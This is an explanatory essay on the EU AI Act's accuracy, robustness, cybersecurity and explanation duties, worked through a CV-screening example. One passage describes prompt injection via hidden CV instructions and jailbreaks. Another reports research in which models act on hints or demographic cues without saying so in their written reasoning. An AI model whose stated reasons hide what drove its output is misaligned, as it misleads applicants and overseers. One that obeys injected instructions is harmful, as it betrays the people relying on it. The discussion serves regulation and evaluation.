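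The best-known test of that principle for chatbots began when a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT invented a story in which he had murdered two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years (Fortune, 2025). On 20 March 2025, noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, filed a complaint against OpenAI on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority (noyb, 2025).

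*AI hallucinations*, noyb's account of the complaint, also describes an earlier case the group brought in April 2024, about a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. OpenAI had replied that it could not correct the data. Such a correction is technically difficult because a language model has no editable field for a birth date and produces the date from parameters that also shape its other answers.

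In a response quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI said that the Norwegian complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT and that online search had since improved accuracy. noyb agrees that the chatbot stopped producing the murder story after an update, but still wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model so that it no longer produces inaccurate results.

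Nobody has ruled on this yet. Ireland's data protection authority had taken the lead by June 2025, and noyb still listed the case as pending some twenty months after filing it. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, Italy's authority, which fined OpenAI, was the only one in Europe that had published a final decision on GDPR violations from ChatGPT's launch period.

The two laws can lead to different results for the same product. If authorities accepted 97% correct claims as an appropriate level of accuracy for the CV summaries, the screening firm would meet Article 15. The 48 false claims would still be about real applicants, who could ask for a correction under the GDPR. Correcting a stored summary is easy, but noyb's complaint leaves it to the authorities to decide what to do about the model repeating the falsehood.

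### Accuracy as fitness for purpose

The term "accuracy" in the AI Act can apply to systems other than classifiers because it never meant the share of correct classifications. When the Commission asked the standards bodies to write standards for the Act, it described accuracy as a system's ability to do the job its developers built it for, and said this differed from statistical accuracy, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report. Nolte and colleagues read the text of the Act similarly. Article 15(3) mentions accuracy and "the relevant accuracy metrics" separately, which suggests that accuracy is a goal and that providers may choose among several ways to measure it.

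On this reading, the term still applies to generative tools, because they have tasks just as classifiers do. The screening firm could test directly whether its summaries serve their purpose, without having to define a correct summary. It might have one group of recruiters draw up a shortlist from the full CVs and another from the summaries, then compare the two lists.

But the firm would have to treat the first group's shortlist as correct, including any prejudice in it, and decide how much difference between the lists is acceptable. Judging accuracy by fitness for purpose replaces the problem of defining "accuracy" with the problem of describing the task, so it helps least where the task is vague. A general chatbot that its vendor presents as good for nearly everything has no particular purpose against which to judge it. A vendor free to choose its metric can also choose a flattering one,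 and the main check on this is Annex IV's requirement to justify the choice.

These provisions contain very little detail that can become outdated, although parts of Annex IV are dated. It requires documentation of "the main classification choices" and mentions labelling procedures for supervised learning. These items apply only where relevant, so a provider of a generative system can legally omit them.

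However, Article 15 covers only high-risk systems, so it wouldn't apply to an ordinary chatbot that invents a murder. The GDPR can apply in that case because the statement concerns an identifiable person, but it doesn't cover false statements about a medicine or a bridge. Even for the CV tool, Article 15 binds the screening firm, although the tendency to invent facts comes largely from a model that another company trained.

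When a generative model answers only "high fit" or "low fit", its accuracy is no harder to measure than an earlier classifier's. Measurement is still manageable when the model makes claims that a tester can check against a CV. It is hardest for assessments such as "thin on leadership", because a provider can report how often recruiters agree with the tool but not how often the tool is right.

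## Robustness and its separation from cybersecurity

A declared accuracy figure describes how a system performed under the conditions in which its provider tested it. Robustness is how much of that performance remains when the conditions change. Engineers call it natural robustness when the data change without anyone meaning harm, for instance because of a new camera or a new CV template, and adversarial robustness when somebody deliberately alters the input to make the system fail.

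The EU documents of 2019 and 2020 used "robustness" for both resistance to attack and resistance to failures that happen without an attacker. The AI Act uses the word only for the second and puts resistance to attack under cybersecurity. This matters a lot for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who have an explicit duty to ensure cybersecurity but no explicit duty to ensure robustness.

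### Accidents and attacks

In their 2020 report for the Commission, Hamon and colleagues separated natural malfunctions from those that an adversary provokes. They illustrated unreliability with the first fatal accident between an autonomous car and a pedestrian, in Arizona in 2018. In the seconds before the impact, the software classified the pedestrian as a vehicle in another lane, then as an unknown static object, then as a bicycle. It placed the bicycle in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the crash. The car's designers had not allowed for people who cross the road outside a crossing, and nobody had tampered with the system.

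An attacker, by contrast, looks for the input that does the most damage. Tests of natural robustness therefore usually measure average performance over many altered cases, while tests of adversarial robustness look for the worst case within a permitted amount of change. A system can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a CV classifier might handle ordinary typing errors but fail against an applicant who has worked out by trial and error which words raise the score.

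Scores against attacks also go out of date, because a good score is little evidence of how a system will handle attacks invented after the test. Hamon and colleagues described a defence called distillation, which makes a model's outputs less sensitive to small changes in the input. Other researchers broke it, and its supporters then improved it. Hamon and colleagues expected this cycle to continue.

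### One system, two verdicts

The usual measure, as Nolte and colleagues describe it, is a subtraction:

robustness gap = performance on clean data − performance on altered data

The smaller the gap, the more robust the system. Any performance metric can go into the formula, and the choice can decide the result.

Suppose a CV classifier screens 1,000 applicants, of whom 50 are suitable. The provider tests it first on ordinary PDF files, then on phone photographs of the same applications, from which text-recognition software extracts the words with some mistakes.

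| | Clean files | Photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable and invited | 40 | 25 | |
| Suitable and rejected | 10 | 25 | |
| Unsuitable and invited | 70 | 70 | |
| Unsuitable and rejected | 880 | 880 | |
| Accuracy | 92% | 90.5% | 1.5 points |
| Balanced accuracy | 86.3% | 71.3% | 15 points |
| Recall | 80% | 50% | 30 points |

A provider that reports accuracy can say that photographs lower it by only 1.5 percentage points. Measured by recall, the same system misses half of the suitable applicants with photographs, instead of a fifth without them. Both figures are correct, but accuracy hardly changes because 950 of the 1,000 applicants are unsuitable and the photographs do not affect how the system classifies them.

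The gap can also make a useless system look robust. The classifier that rejects everyone has a gap of zero because it gives the same answer whatever the file looks like. A robustness figure therefore means little unless the provider also reports the starting level. Article 15 names no metric and sets no required level for robustness, just as it doesn't for accuracy.

### Robust in what respect, and against what

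Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that a claim of robustness is incomplete until it specifies which aspect of performance has to stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes the system has to withstand ("robustness to what"), because robustness is not a fixed property of a system.

The performance measure that has to stay stable depends on which errors do the most harm. In a filter that selects videos for children, developers would protect precision, because blocking some harmless videos is better than showing a harmful one. In a system for spotting shoplifters, a shop might accept false alarms to protect recall. The changes a system needs to withstand also depend on its use, its data and the type of model. Attacks are a serious concern for a self-driving car, but not necessarily for an epidemiologist's forecast of how a virus will spread. An instruction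 such as "robust to dissimilar inputs" is too vague to test, since a model may handle varied inputs within its own field and fail completely outside it.

They support the argument by comparing two studies of medical image classifiers, both of which are convolutional neural networks, a standard design for images. One classifier detects kidney cancer in slides of stained tissue. Its researchers trained it on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, an archive of tumour data, and tested it on slides from Aachen. They counted how often six kinds of attack succeeded, each at three strengths, and tried two methods of training the model to resist them.

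In the other study, researchers trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on more X-rays from Shenzhen and on an American collection that also contained other lung abnormalities. They wanted to know whether a model trained on patients in one country would work on patients in another, and there was no attacker. Both studies used AUROC, a metric of how well a model's scores separate positive cases from negative ones across all possible cut-offs.

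The comparison shows that two reasonable robustness tests can differ widely even for closely related products, but it is weaker evidence that the products need different tests. Both products face both kinds of danger, since a pathology laboratory can replace its scanner and somebody can tamper with an X-ray. The researchers may have chosen their tests as much for their own interests as for the risks to patients. The AI Act would also require the providers of both products to consider both dangers, because Article 15 covers cybersecurity, which most of the kidney study's tests concern, and robustness, which the tuberculosis study's tests concern.

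### How attacks left the definition

The EU policy debate on AI began before robustness was separated from cybersecurity. In its summary of the Expert Group's 2019 guidelines, the European Commission explained "technical robustness and safety" as the need for AI systems to be "resilient and secure". Its White Paper of February 2020 listed four possible requirements under "robustness and accuracy". Systems should be robust and accurate throughout their life, or at least have their accuracy stated correctly. Their outcomes should be reproducible. They should deal adequately with errors and inconsistencies, and resist both overt attacks and "more subtle attempts to manipulate data or algorithms themselves".

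Nolte and colleagues trace the change to the Commission's proposal of April 2021, which moved resilience against attacks into a separate cybersecurity requirement. A plausible reason is that the EU already had a cybersecurity agency and a certification law, and could connect AI to both. Reproducibility disappeared as a separate requirement, and Article 15 now requires only that systems "perform consistently". The looser wording helps sellers of generative tools, since a model whose output is partly random would have trouble reproducing an assessment word for word.

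### Article 15(4): errors, faults and feedback loops

The robustness paragraph in the European Commission's copy of Article 15 concerns "errors, faults or inconsistencies" that may arise inside the system or in its surroundings, in particular when it interacts with people or other systems. These terms fit a crashed server or a missing date of birth better than the tuberculosis case, because an American X-ray is not an error. Recital 75 also mentions unexpected situations, and Article 15(1) requires consistent performance, so natural changes in the data are probably covered, though the robustness paragraph does not mention them.

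Systems must be "as resilient as possible" against such problems, a phrase that Nolte and colleagues examine. This is in tension with Article 15(1), which requires an "appropriate" level of robustness. A provider can stop adding safeguards once the level is appropriate, but another safeguard is nearly always possible.

The difference matters in practice because making a system more robust can make it less accurate. Hamon and colleagues warned that building security into a learning system from the start would probably lower its performance. Suppose the provider of the CV classifier retrains it on blurred and garbled text. Recall on photographs rises from 50% to 70%, but recall on clean files falls from 80% to 76%. If a tenth of suitable applicants send photographs, the retrained tool finds 75.4% of all suitable applicants, compared with 77% before. Retraining increases the overall share found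 only if more than one in six suitable applicants send photographs. Read literally, "as resilient as possible" favours retraining in every case. Weighing the two losses is more sensible, but a provider that does so has to rely on the word "appropriate" in the first paragraph to justify it.

Article 15(4) then suggests technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. Redundancy is familiar in hardware engineering, where a second sensor takes over when the first breaks. A second copy of the same model is a poor backup because it makes the same mistakes. A different model helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. For the CV tool, the better fail-safe is to send unreadable applications to a recruiter instead of giving them a low score.

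The paragraph ends with a rule for systems that continue to learn after they are on the market. Their developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of what the Act calls "feedback loops", in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The CV classifier could create one if it kept learning from new hiring decisions. It gives low scores to applicants with career breaks, so recruiters rarely meet any. The new data would then contain hardly any successful employees with career breaks, which would reinforce the low scores.

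Large generative models usually do not learn in this sense during use, because their parameters stay fixed until the developer trains a new version. Yet their outputs can return as inputs in other ways. A screening tool may process its own earlier summaries from the applicant database, and a developer may train a later model on text that an earlier one generated. It is doubtful that such a product "continues to learn", although the loop can do the same harm. The drafters tied the rule to continued training, and that detail is now out of date.

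### Article 15(5): attacks by outsiders

High-risk systems must also withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The safeguards must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, which is a less absolute standard than "as resilient as possible". The weaknesses to address, where appropriate, include poisoned training data and "model flaws", an undefined term.

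Because the law separates robustness from cybersecurity, classifying a failure depends on who changed the input and why, which an engineer's test does not record. For example, a CV might repeat the word "logistics" nine times and get too high a score. The failure concerns robustness if the applicant writes clumsily, but cybersecurity if the applicant was trying to trick the software. Many applicants will have followed a careers website's advice to match the wording of the advertisement, and their cases are hard to classify. A careful provider would test for repetition either way, but its lawyers would have to decide under which heading to document the result.

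Nolte and colleagues also find a conflict with the 2019 Cybersecurity Act, which defines cybersecurity as the activities needed to protect network and information systems, their users and other affected people from cyber threats. A cyber threat is any potential "circumstance, event or action" that could damage or disrupt them, which includes a flooded server room or an employee's mistake. Article 15(5) of the AI Act, by contrast, requires an attempt by an unauthorised outsider. Part of what the AI Act calls robustness would therefore be cybersecurity under the older definition.

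The unclear line between robustness and cybersecurity usually matters little for a high-risk system, since the provider must meet both requirements, but it can cause problems when the provider wants to rely on a certificate. Under Article 42 of the AI Act, authorities presume that a system certified under a Cybersecurity Act scheme meets the cybersecurity requirement of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers it. The certificate may therefore use a broader concept of cybersecurity than Article 15 does, without covering adversarial examples.

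The 2026 amendment added a provision aligning the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement with a third law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of products with digital components. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* lists the provision as applying from 2 August 2026, well before Article 15 applies to hiring software.

### Testing a system that writes and acts

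Calculating the robustness gap requires a score on clean data. For open-ended text that score is already uncertain, which makes the gap uncertain too. The provider of the generative screening tool could avoid part of this problem by testing only for stability, that is, by changing the layout of a CV and checking whether the recommendation changes. But the recommendation may also change when the same file is submitted twice. If that happens for 6 CVs in 100, and a new layout changes the recommendation for 9 in 100, only about three of the nine changes are due to the layout. A provider that never ran the repeat test would report about three times the real effect.

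Defining a small change is also harder in text. Research on images assumes that an alteration is too slight to affect what a person sees, so the correct label stays the same. In text, replacing "has" with "had" can change whether an applicant currently holds a driving licence. Tamponi and colleagues cite work on text classifiers that measures how much wording can be substituted before the prediction changes. This method requires a single prediction that either changes or does not. They also mention a test for language models that answer medical questions, in which the tester adds misleading details about the patient. That works well when the question has a known answer, but there is no known answer for a written assessment of a candidate.

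For harmful output, there is not even an agreed definition of failure. Hamon and colleagues met the same difficulty with software that detects malicious files. Nobody can prove that such software never passes a malicious file as harmless, because "malicious" has no formal specification and nobody can collect every malicious file that might exist. Developers can only check known examples and close variations of them. Harmful text is even harder to define, because a paragraph on dangerous doses of a medicine may help a nurse and endanger somebody else, and reviewers disagree about many such cases. If testers make 500 attempts to get harmful replies from a chatbot, a strict reviewer might count 60 successes and a lenient one 25, which gives an attack success rate of 12% or 5% for the same replies.

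Mathematical proof does not solve the problem. The methods that Hamon and colleagues reviewed could guarantee stable outputs only near a given input, and they did not yet scale to large networks. An attacker can also send a chatbot any message, so the attack does not have to stay near a particular input.

Some attacks come from someone other than the system's user. A generative model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it can mistake part of the material for an instruction. For example, a job applicant could hide a sentence in a CV that tells the model to recommend them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Article 15(5) does not name it, but the definition of adversarial examples, "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", is broad enough to include it, even though the term was once illustrated with a picture of a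 mislabelled school bus. The applicant is allowed to submit a CV but not to instruct the tool, and so probably counts as an unauthorised third party.

Jailbreaks are harder to classify. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that a chatbot gives an answer its developer trained it to refuse. Nolte and colleagues treat this as a matter of cybersecurity, which makes sense technically because the user exploits a vulnerability. Legally, one can object that a paying customer is authorised to use the chatbot and is hardly a third party. Permission to use a product probably does not include permission to defeat its safeguards, but Article 15(5) does not settle the point.

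Small weaknesses compound in agents, which are systems that carry out a task through a series of actions. Suppose a hiring agent reads applications, checks calendars, writes to candidates and updates a database, taking 30 steps in a typical job. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds in about 74% of cases. If unfamiliar file formats lower the rate per step by two points, to 97%, the job succeeds in only about 40%. The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that one failure ruins the job, whereas a good agent corrects some of its errors. Still, a provider that tests only single steps can miss most of the loss in reliability.

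Any document or web page the agent opens may also contain hostile instructions, and their effect may appear many steps later. The old-fashioned advice in Article 15(4) is useful here because a fail-safe plan can require a recruiter's approval before the agent sends rejections, whatever caused the error.

Providers can measure the stability of a generative model's fixed-format answers about as well as they can measure a classifier's. They can measure the stability of a long assessment only roughly, and a figure for resistance to harmful requests depends on who judged the replies. Standards could resolve some of these problems by specifying the judge and the procedure, but Tamponi and colleagues found that existing and planned robustness standards mostly did not cover generative models.

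### The missing duty for general-purpose models

The Joint Research Centre's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, which analyses Article 15 as proposed in 2021, stresses that the cybersecurity requirement applies to the whole system, because a model is only one component of it. Both duties for the CV tool therefore fall on the screening firm.

Article 55 applies if the underlying model has what the Act calls systemic risk, which broadly means that it is among the most capable. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Article 55 does not explicitly require robustness. Nolte and colleagues point out this omission and discuss possible reasons for it, since the Act gives none.

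One explanation is that robustness means stable performance, and a model without a particular purpose has no particular performance to keep stable. This is partly right, but it would also imply that general models cannot be tested. Legislators evidently thought they could be, since the same article requires developers to evaluate these models with standardised methods. A developer could, for example, report the robustness gap on twenty common tasks.

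Legislators may instead have meant to leave robustness to the companies that build high-risk systems on top of the models. This fits the structure of the Act, in which product requirements depend on how the product is used. The approach works when the system provider can compensate for a model's weaknesses, for instance by converting photographs to clean text before the model processes them, but it works badly when only retraining would help. It also gives no protection to people who use a general chatbot for something outside the high-risk list.

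The drafters may also have thought the other duties in Article 55 were sufficient. Adversarial testing covers much of what engineers call adversarial robustness, and recital 115 lists "circumvention of safety measures", model theft and accidental leaks among the matters that cybersecurity should take into account. This list suggests that the drafters were thinking about keeping dangerous models and capabilities out of the wrong hands, and had not set out to apply only half of Article 15 to these models. This seems the most likely explanation, though only the negotiators' papers could confirm it.

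If it is right, the scope gap is narrower than the missing word makes it appear. Developers of models with systemic risk have to address attacks, and accidents serious enough to count as a systemic risk, but not ordinary unreliability. The Cybersecurity Act could cover some of that unreliability, since its broad definition of a cyber threat can include accidental disruptions. But it would take a generous reading to count a drop in recall on photographed CVs as a cybersecurity incident.

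Article 55 places no duties on developers of general-purpose models without systemic risk. If such a developer releases an update that reads clean files better but photographs worse, the screening firm cannot use Article 15 to make the developer repair the model, even though the firm's own tool has to perform consistently. The firm can go back to the earlier version if the developer still offers it, add a step that cleans up the text, or change supplier.

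## Explainability: from a principle to a limited right

Explainability concerns why an AI system produced a particular result, such as why a screening tool gave a rejected job applicant a low score. A provider can report how often the tool is right and how well it handles photographed CVs without answering that question. Researchers disagree about whether "interpretability" means the same thing as "explainability". In 2020 Hamon and colleagues found that most methods for explaining AI did not start from a formal definition of an explanation, although psychologists had studied the subject for decades. Researchers were already asking in the 1980s how to explain expert systems, which followed rules that people had written.

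### From "explicability" to "interpret a system's output"

In the Expert Group's 2019 guidelines, explicability was an ethical principle and explainability was a part of transparency. Explicability was broader because it also covered openness about what a system is for and what it can do. In the passage reproduced by the EU-funded research project PANELFIT, explainability concerned the ability to explain a system's technical processes and the human decisions around them, such as the choice to use the system in a particular field.

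In the passage quoted in *Explicability*, a page of an online ethics guide, the group wanted decisions to be explainable "to the extent possible" and admitted that it isn't always possible to tell which combination of inputs produced a result. For these "black box" cases it accepted substitutes, such as traceability and auditability, provided that the system as a whole respected fundamental rights. The group expected more explicability as the consequences of an error became more serious.

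Hamon and colleagues were more demanding when they called for explainability by design. They argued, too strongly, that a sound explanation guarantees that a model has found real causes and not accidental correlations. If a CV classifier relies on applicants' postcodes, a good explanation will reveal it, but finding out whether postcodes have anything to do with job performance takes evidence from outside the model. They also warned that a result an engineer can interpret may still be no use as an explanation to a patient or a court, and that warning has held up better.

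The articles of the AI Act describe what people should be able to do instead of naming a technical property. Article 13, in the European Commission's online copy, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, "the interpretation tools and methods available". They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output.

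"Interpret" has a weak and a strong sense. A recruiter who knows that a score of 0.72 is above the cut-off of 0.6 has interpreted it in the weak sense, even without knowing why the applicant got 0.72. Article 13 comes closest to requiring the reasons in its list of what the instructions for use must contain. The provider must describe the system's capacity to supply information "relevant to explain its output", but only "where applicable", so a provider whose tool has no such capacity could argue that it has nothing to describe. The aai-institute's engineering guide *Transparency and Provision of Information* sensibly treats explainability techniques as a way to comply with Article 13, but the article does not prescribe any technique.

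### What Article 86 gives a rejected applicant

Articles 13 and 14 help the recruiter, while the applicant has to rely on Article 86. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) points out that the Commission's original proposal regulated companies and gave the people affected no individual rights.

Article 86, in the European Commission's copy, entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer if four conditions hold. The system must be listed in Annex III as high-risk. The deployer must have based a decision on its output. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree. The person must also consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This last condition depends on the person's own view, so an employer can't refuse to explain a rejected job application simply because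 it thinks the rejection did no harm.

The explanation has to cover the role of the AI system in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". An employer might describe the tool's role by writing that it ranked forty applicants and that a recruiter read the ten best-ranked applications. The employer might then give a main element of the decision by writing that this applicant came 31st, mainly because her CV showed little experience in logistics. This explanation does not describe how the tool arrived at the ranking, and the article does not clearly require it to.

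The article does not cover systems for critical infrastructure, such as those that help run a power grid, although Annex III lists them. It also does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are regulated products, so a patient could not use it to demand an explanation of a decision based on such a diagnostic device. EU or national law can restrict the right further, and the right applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already grant it.

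Recital 171 refers to decisions based "mainly" on a system's output, but the article does not include the word "mainly". Suppose a recruiter reads all forty CVs and uses the system's ranking only to settle close cases. An applicant who narrowly missed an interview has a claim under the wording of the article, but the employer would cite the recital to argue that the decision was not based mainly on the ranking. A court may use the recital to interpret "on the basis of" in the article.

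Even the date from which Article 86 applies is unclear. The 2026 amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. According to the amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, everything outside the listed exceptions has applied since 2 August 2026. A job applicant could therefore claim an explanation today. The employer could reply that no hiring tool counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. This is probably the better reading, since Article 86 covers only decisions based on high-risk systems.

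BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, warns that the right could become "a purely formal obligation" without official guidelines. BEUC wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly when they refuse. It also wants explanations to be detailed enough for a person to recognise a breach of the Act and complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. BEUC campaigned for Article 86, so it has an interest in a broad reading, but it is right that somebody who receives only a vague letter can't tell whether there is anything to complain about. Some national help already exists, such as a manual for businesses commissioned by Austria's Ministry of Social Affairs (2025), which covers how to respond to requests.

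### The older right in data protection law

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, and lawyers argued for years over whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her creditworthiness insufficient. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that indicated very good credit standing and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that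 this explanation was not enough. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcement, then decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already met its obligation, although it had sent her nothing further.

CK challenged the council's decision in another court, which asked an expert what information she should receive. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court thought nobody could check whether the company's account was true without this much detail.

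The Court of Justice took a different approach, holding that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy this, because she could not be expected to understand them. But the complexity of a system does not excuse the company from explaining it. The judges suggested that, for profiling of this kind, it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data, the company must give the material to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not make a general rule excluding access to trade secrets.

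The two rights overlap without matching.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Decisions a deployer takes on the basis of output from a listed high-risk system, with comparable effects |
| Who must explain | The controller, which decides why and how to process the data | The deployer |
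| What to explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Trade secrets | An authority or court weighs them in each case | No rule in the article, though other law may restrict the right |

"Solely automated" covers more than it seems to. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the same court held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. A ranking that recruiters almost always follow may also count, in which case the GDPR right would apply. Article 86 matters most when a recruiter actually decides and the tool only contributes. AlgoSoc expected Article 86 to have limited practical effect for similar reasons.

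BEUC argues that the judgment should also govern Article 86, because both laws use the word "meaningful" and both are meant to let people defend their rights. The argument is persuasive on clarity, since an employer can hardly satisfy Article 86 by sending a formula. It is weaker on content, because the judges derived the duty to explain the principles "actually applied" from a provision about the logic of automated processing, whereas Article 86 refers to the role of the system and the main elements of the decision. Whether Article 86 also requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied" matters a great deal for generative tools.

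### Explaining a classifier

Two kinds of explanation are common for a single decision, and Hamon and colleagues' scholarship example can illustrate both. A university's software rejects a student's scholarship application because her average mark is 12.6 and the scholarship requires more than 14.

Feature attribution divides a result among the inputs that produced it. Suppose her average comes from five subjects, with marks of 16, 14, 13, 11 and 9. The method first needs a baseline, a reference student with whom to compare her. It then calculates how much each mark raises or lowers her average relative to that baseline. Because an average is a simple sum divided by five, the calculation is

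contribution of a mark = (her mark − baseline mark) / 5

The table uses two baselines. One is a student with 14 in every subject, exactly at the limit. The other is a typical applicant, whose average is 12.8.

| Subject | Her mark | Contribution, baseline of 14 | Typical applicant's mark | Contribution, typical baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 16 | +0.4 | 15 | +0.2 |
| French | 14 | 0 | 15 | −0.2 |
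| Biology | 13 | −0.2 | 12 | +0.2 |
| Chemistry | 11 | −0.6 | 10 | +0.2 |
| Geography | 9 | −1.0 | 12 | −0.6 |
| Total | 12.6 (average) | −1.4 | 12.8 (average) | −0.2 |

Each set of contributions adds up to the difference between her average and the baseline's, but chemistry counts against her in one explanation and in her favour in the other. Both are correct, because one explains why she fell short of the limit and the other why she did slightly worse than a typical applicant. An explanation is therefore incomplete if the provider does not state the baseline.

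In most classifiers, the effect of one input can depend on another. A CV classifier might raise a score by 0.3 only if the applicant has both a forklift licence and warehouse experience. If the two are added one at a time, whichever comes second accounts for the whole 0.3. Shapley values, a widely used method, average each input's contribution over all possible orders, which gives 0.15 to each. This is a fair convention, but an applicant who read these figures might wrongly conclude that the licence alone would have raised her score by 0.15.

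If the model is too complex to analyse directly, engineers can query it with many altered versions of the same CV and fit a simple model to its outputs. The simple model serves as the explanation. Hamon and colleagues warned that these methods are also statistical and make errors, so an explanation can be wrong even when the classifier works as intended.

To produce a counterfactual explanation, the software searches for a change in the input, usually the smallest one, that would reverse the decision. For the student, that change is an increase of more than 1.4 points, which would bring her average above 14. She can understand this without knowing how the software works, and she can check it. If the university recorded a mark wrongly and her true average is 14.2, she has grounds for an appeal. The Court of Justice had this kind of information in mind when it referred to variations in CK's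 data.

A counterfactual can also mislead by leaving things out. The student needs more than seven extra points in total across her individual marks, and she could have earned them in geography alone or spread over all five subjects. The software has to select which change to report. For a job applicant, the smallest change on paper might be three more years of experience or a different age, and a provider could be tempted to mention only the experience.

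### When a generative model gives the reasons

Counterfactual tests still work on a generative screening tool if it chooses from a fixed set of answers. Suppose the firm submits a CV with a career break 200 times and gets "high fit" in 41% of the runs. It then fills the gap with ordinary employment, changes nothing else, and gets "high fit" in 58%. The career break lowers this applicant's chance of a "high fit" by about 17 percentage points, give or take ten. This is evidence about what the tool does, and the firm can get it without access to the model's inner workings. But each question takes hundreds of runs, and the test can only confirm suspicions that somebody already has. If the tool produces a two-page written assessment instead, the tester also has to decide which differences in the text count as a different result.

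It is much easier to ask the model why it ranked a candidate low. A generative model can answer, for example, that the candidate lacks leadership experience. But it generates this explanation the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in that process ensures that the reasons it gives are the ones that determined the ranking.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two. When asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one, which was not the method it had used.

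Another candidate is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This looks more promising because the model can use that text to reach its conclusion. Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested such reasoning in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

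The evaluation group METR repeated the experiment later in 2025 with clues that took real work to use, and found that models disclosed them far more often. The earlier figures therefore do not mean that written reasoning is false most of the time. A model that has to decode a clue step by step tends to write out the steps, but it can act on a professor's opinion without writing anything. METR's finding offers little reassurance about hiring, where the influences that worry people most, such as a name or a career break, take no work to use.

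In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks had several leading models screen CVs that differed only in signs of the applicant's race and gender. When the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to be selective, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12%, in favour of black and female candidates. The models could also infer such characteristics from indirect clues, such as the applicant's college, and the resulting bias did not show in their written reasoning. If an employer copied that reasoning into an Article 86 letter, the applicant would receive a fluent explanation that left out a decisive factor.

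All these models are old, and the percentages may be different for current ones. The underlying difficulty remains, however, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

The remaining candidate is to analyse the model's internal workings, which does not depend on the model's own account. To repair the bias they had found, Karvonen and Marks located patterns in the models' internal numbers that corresponded to race and gender and neutralised them, which brought the differences in interview rates below 2.5%. They needed access to those numbers, so they could do this only on open models, not on the commercial ones they had tested. The method is less advanced as a source of explanations. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their tracing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those were mostly short. A screening firm that rents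 a model over the internet usually lacks the access needed for either use.

### Did leaving out the word save the duty or empty it?

The argument for the Act's wording is that a technical term would have tied it to the techniques of 2020. Suppose Article 13 had required "explainability" and a standard had defined it as a ranked list of input features. The provider of a generative tool could still produce such a list, ranking thousands of words from the CV and the instructions by influence, but a recruiter would learn almost nothing from it. A duty to enable people to interpret the output avoids this problem because it states the purpose and leaves the method open.

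The opposing case is that the wording lasts because it demands so little. If "the interpretation tools and methods available" are poor, the overseer can take only poor ones into account. A strict requirement for real explanations might have done some good because it would have been hard to meet. It might have kept employers using simpler tools for decisions about people, whereas the AI Act lets them switch to models that nobody can fully explain. Hamon and colleagues described a debate over whether interpretable models have to be less accurate, and some researchers think that simple models with well-chosen inputs can often do as well.

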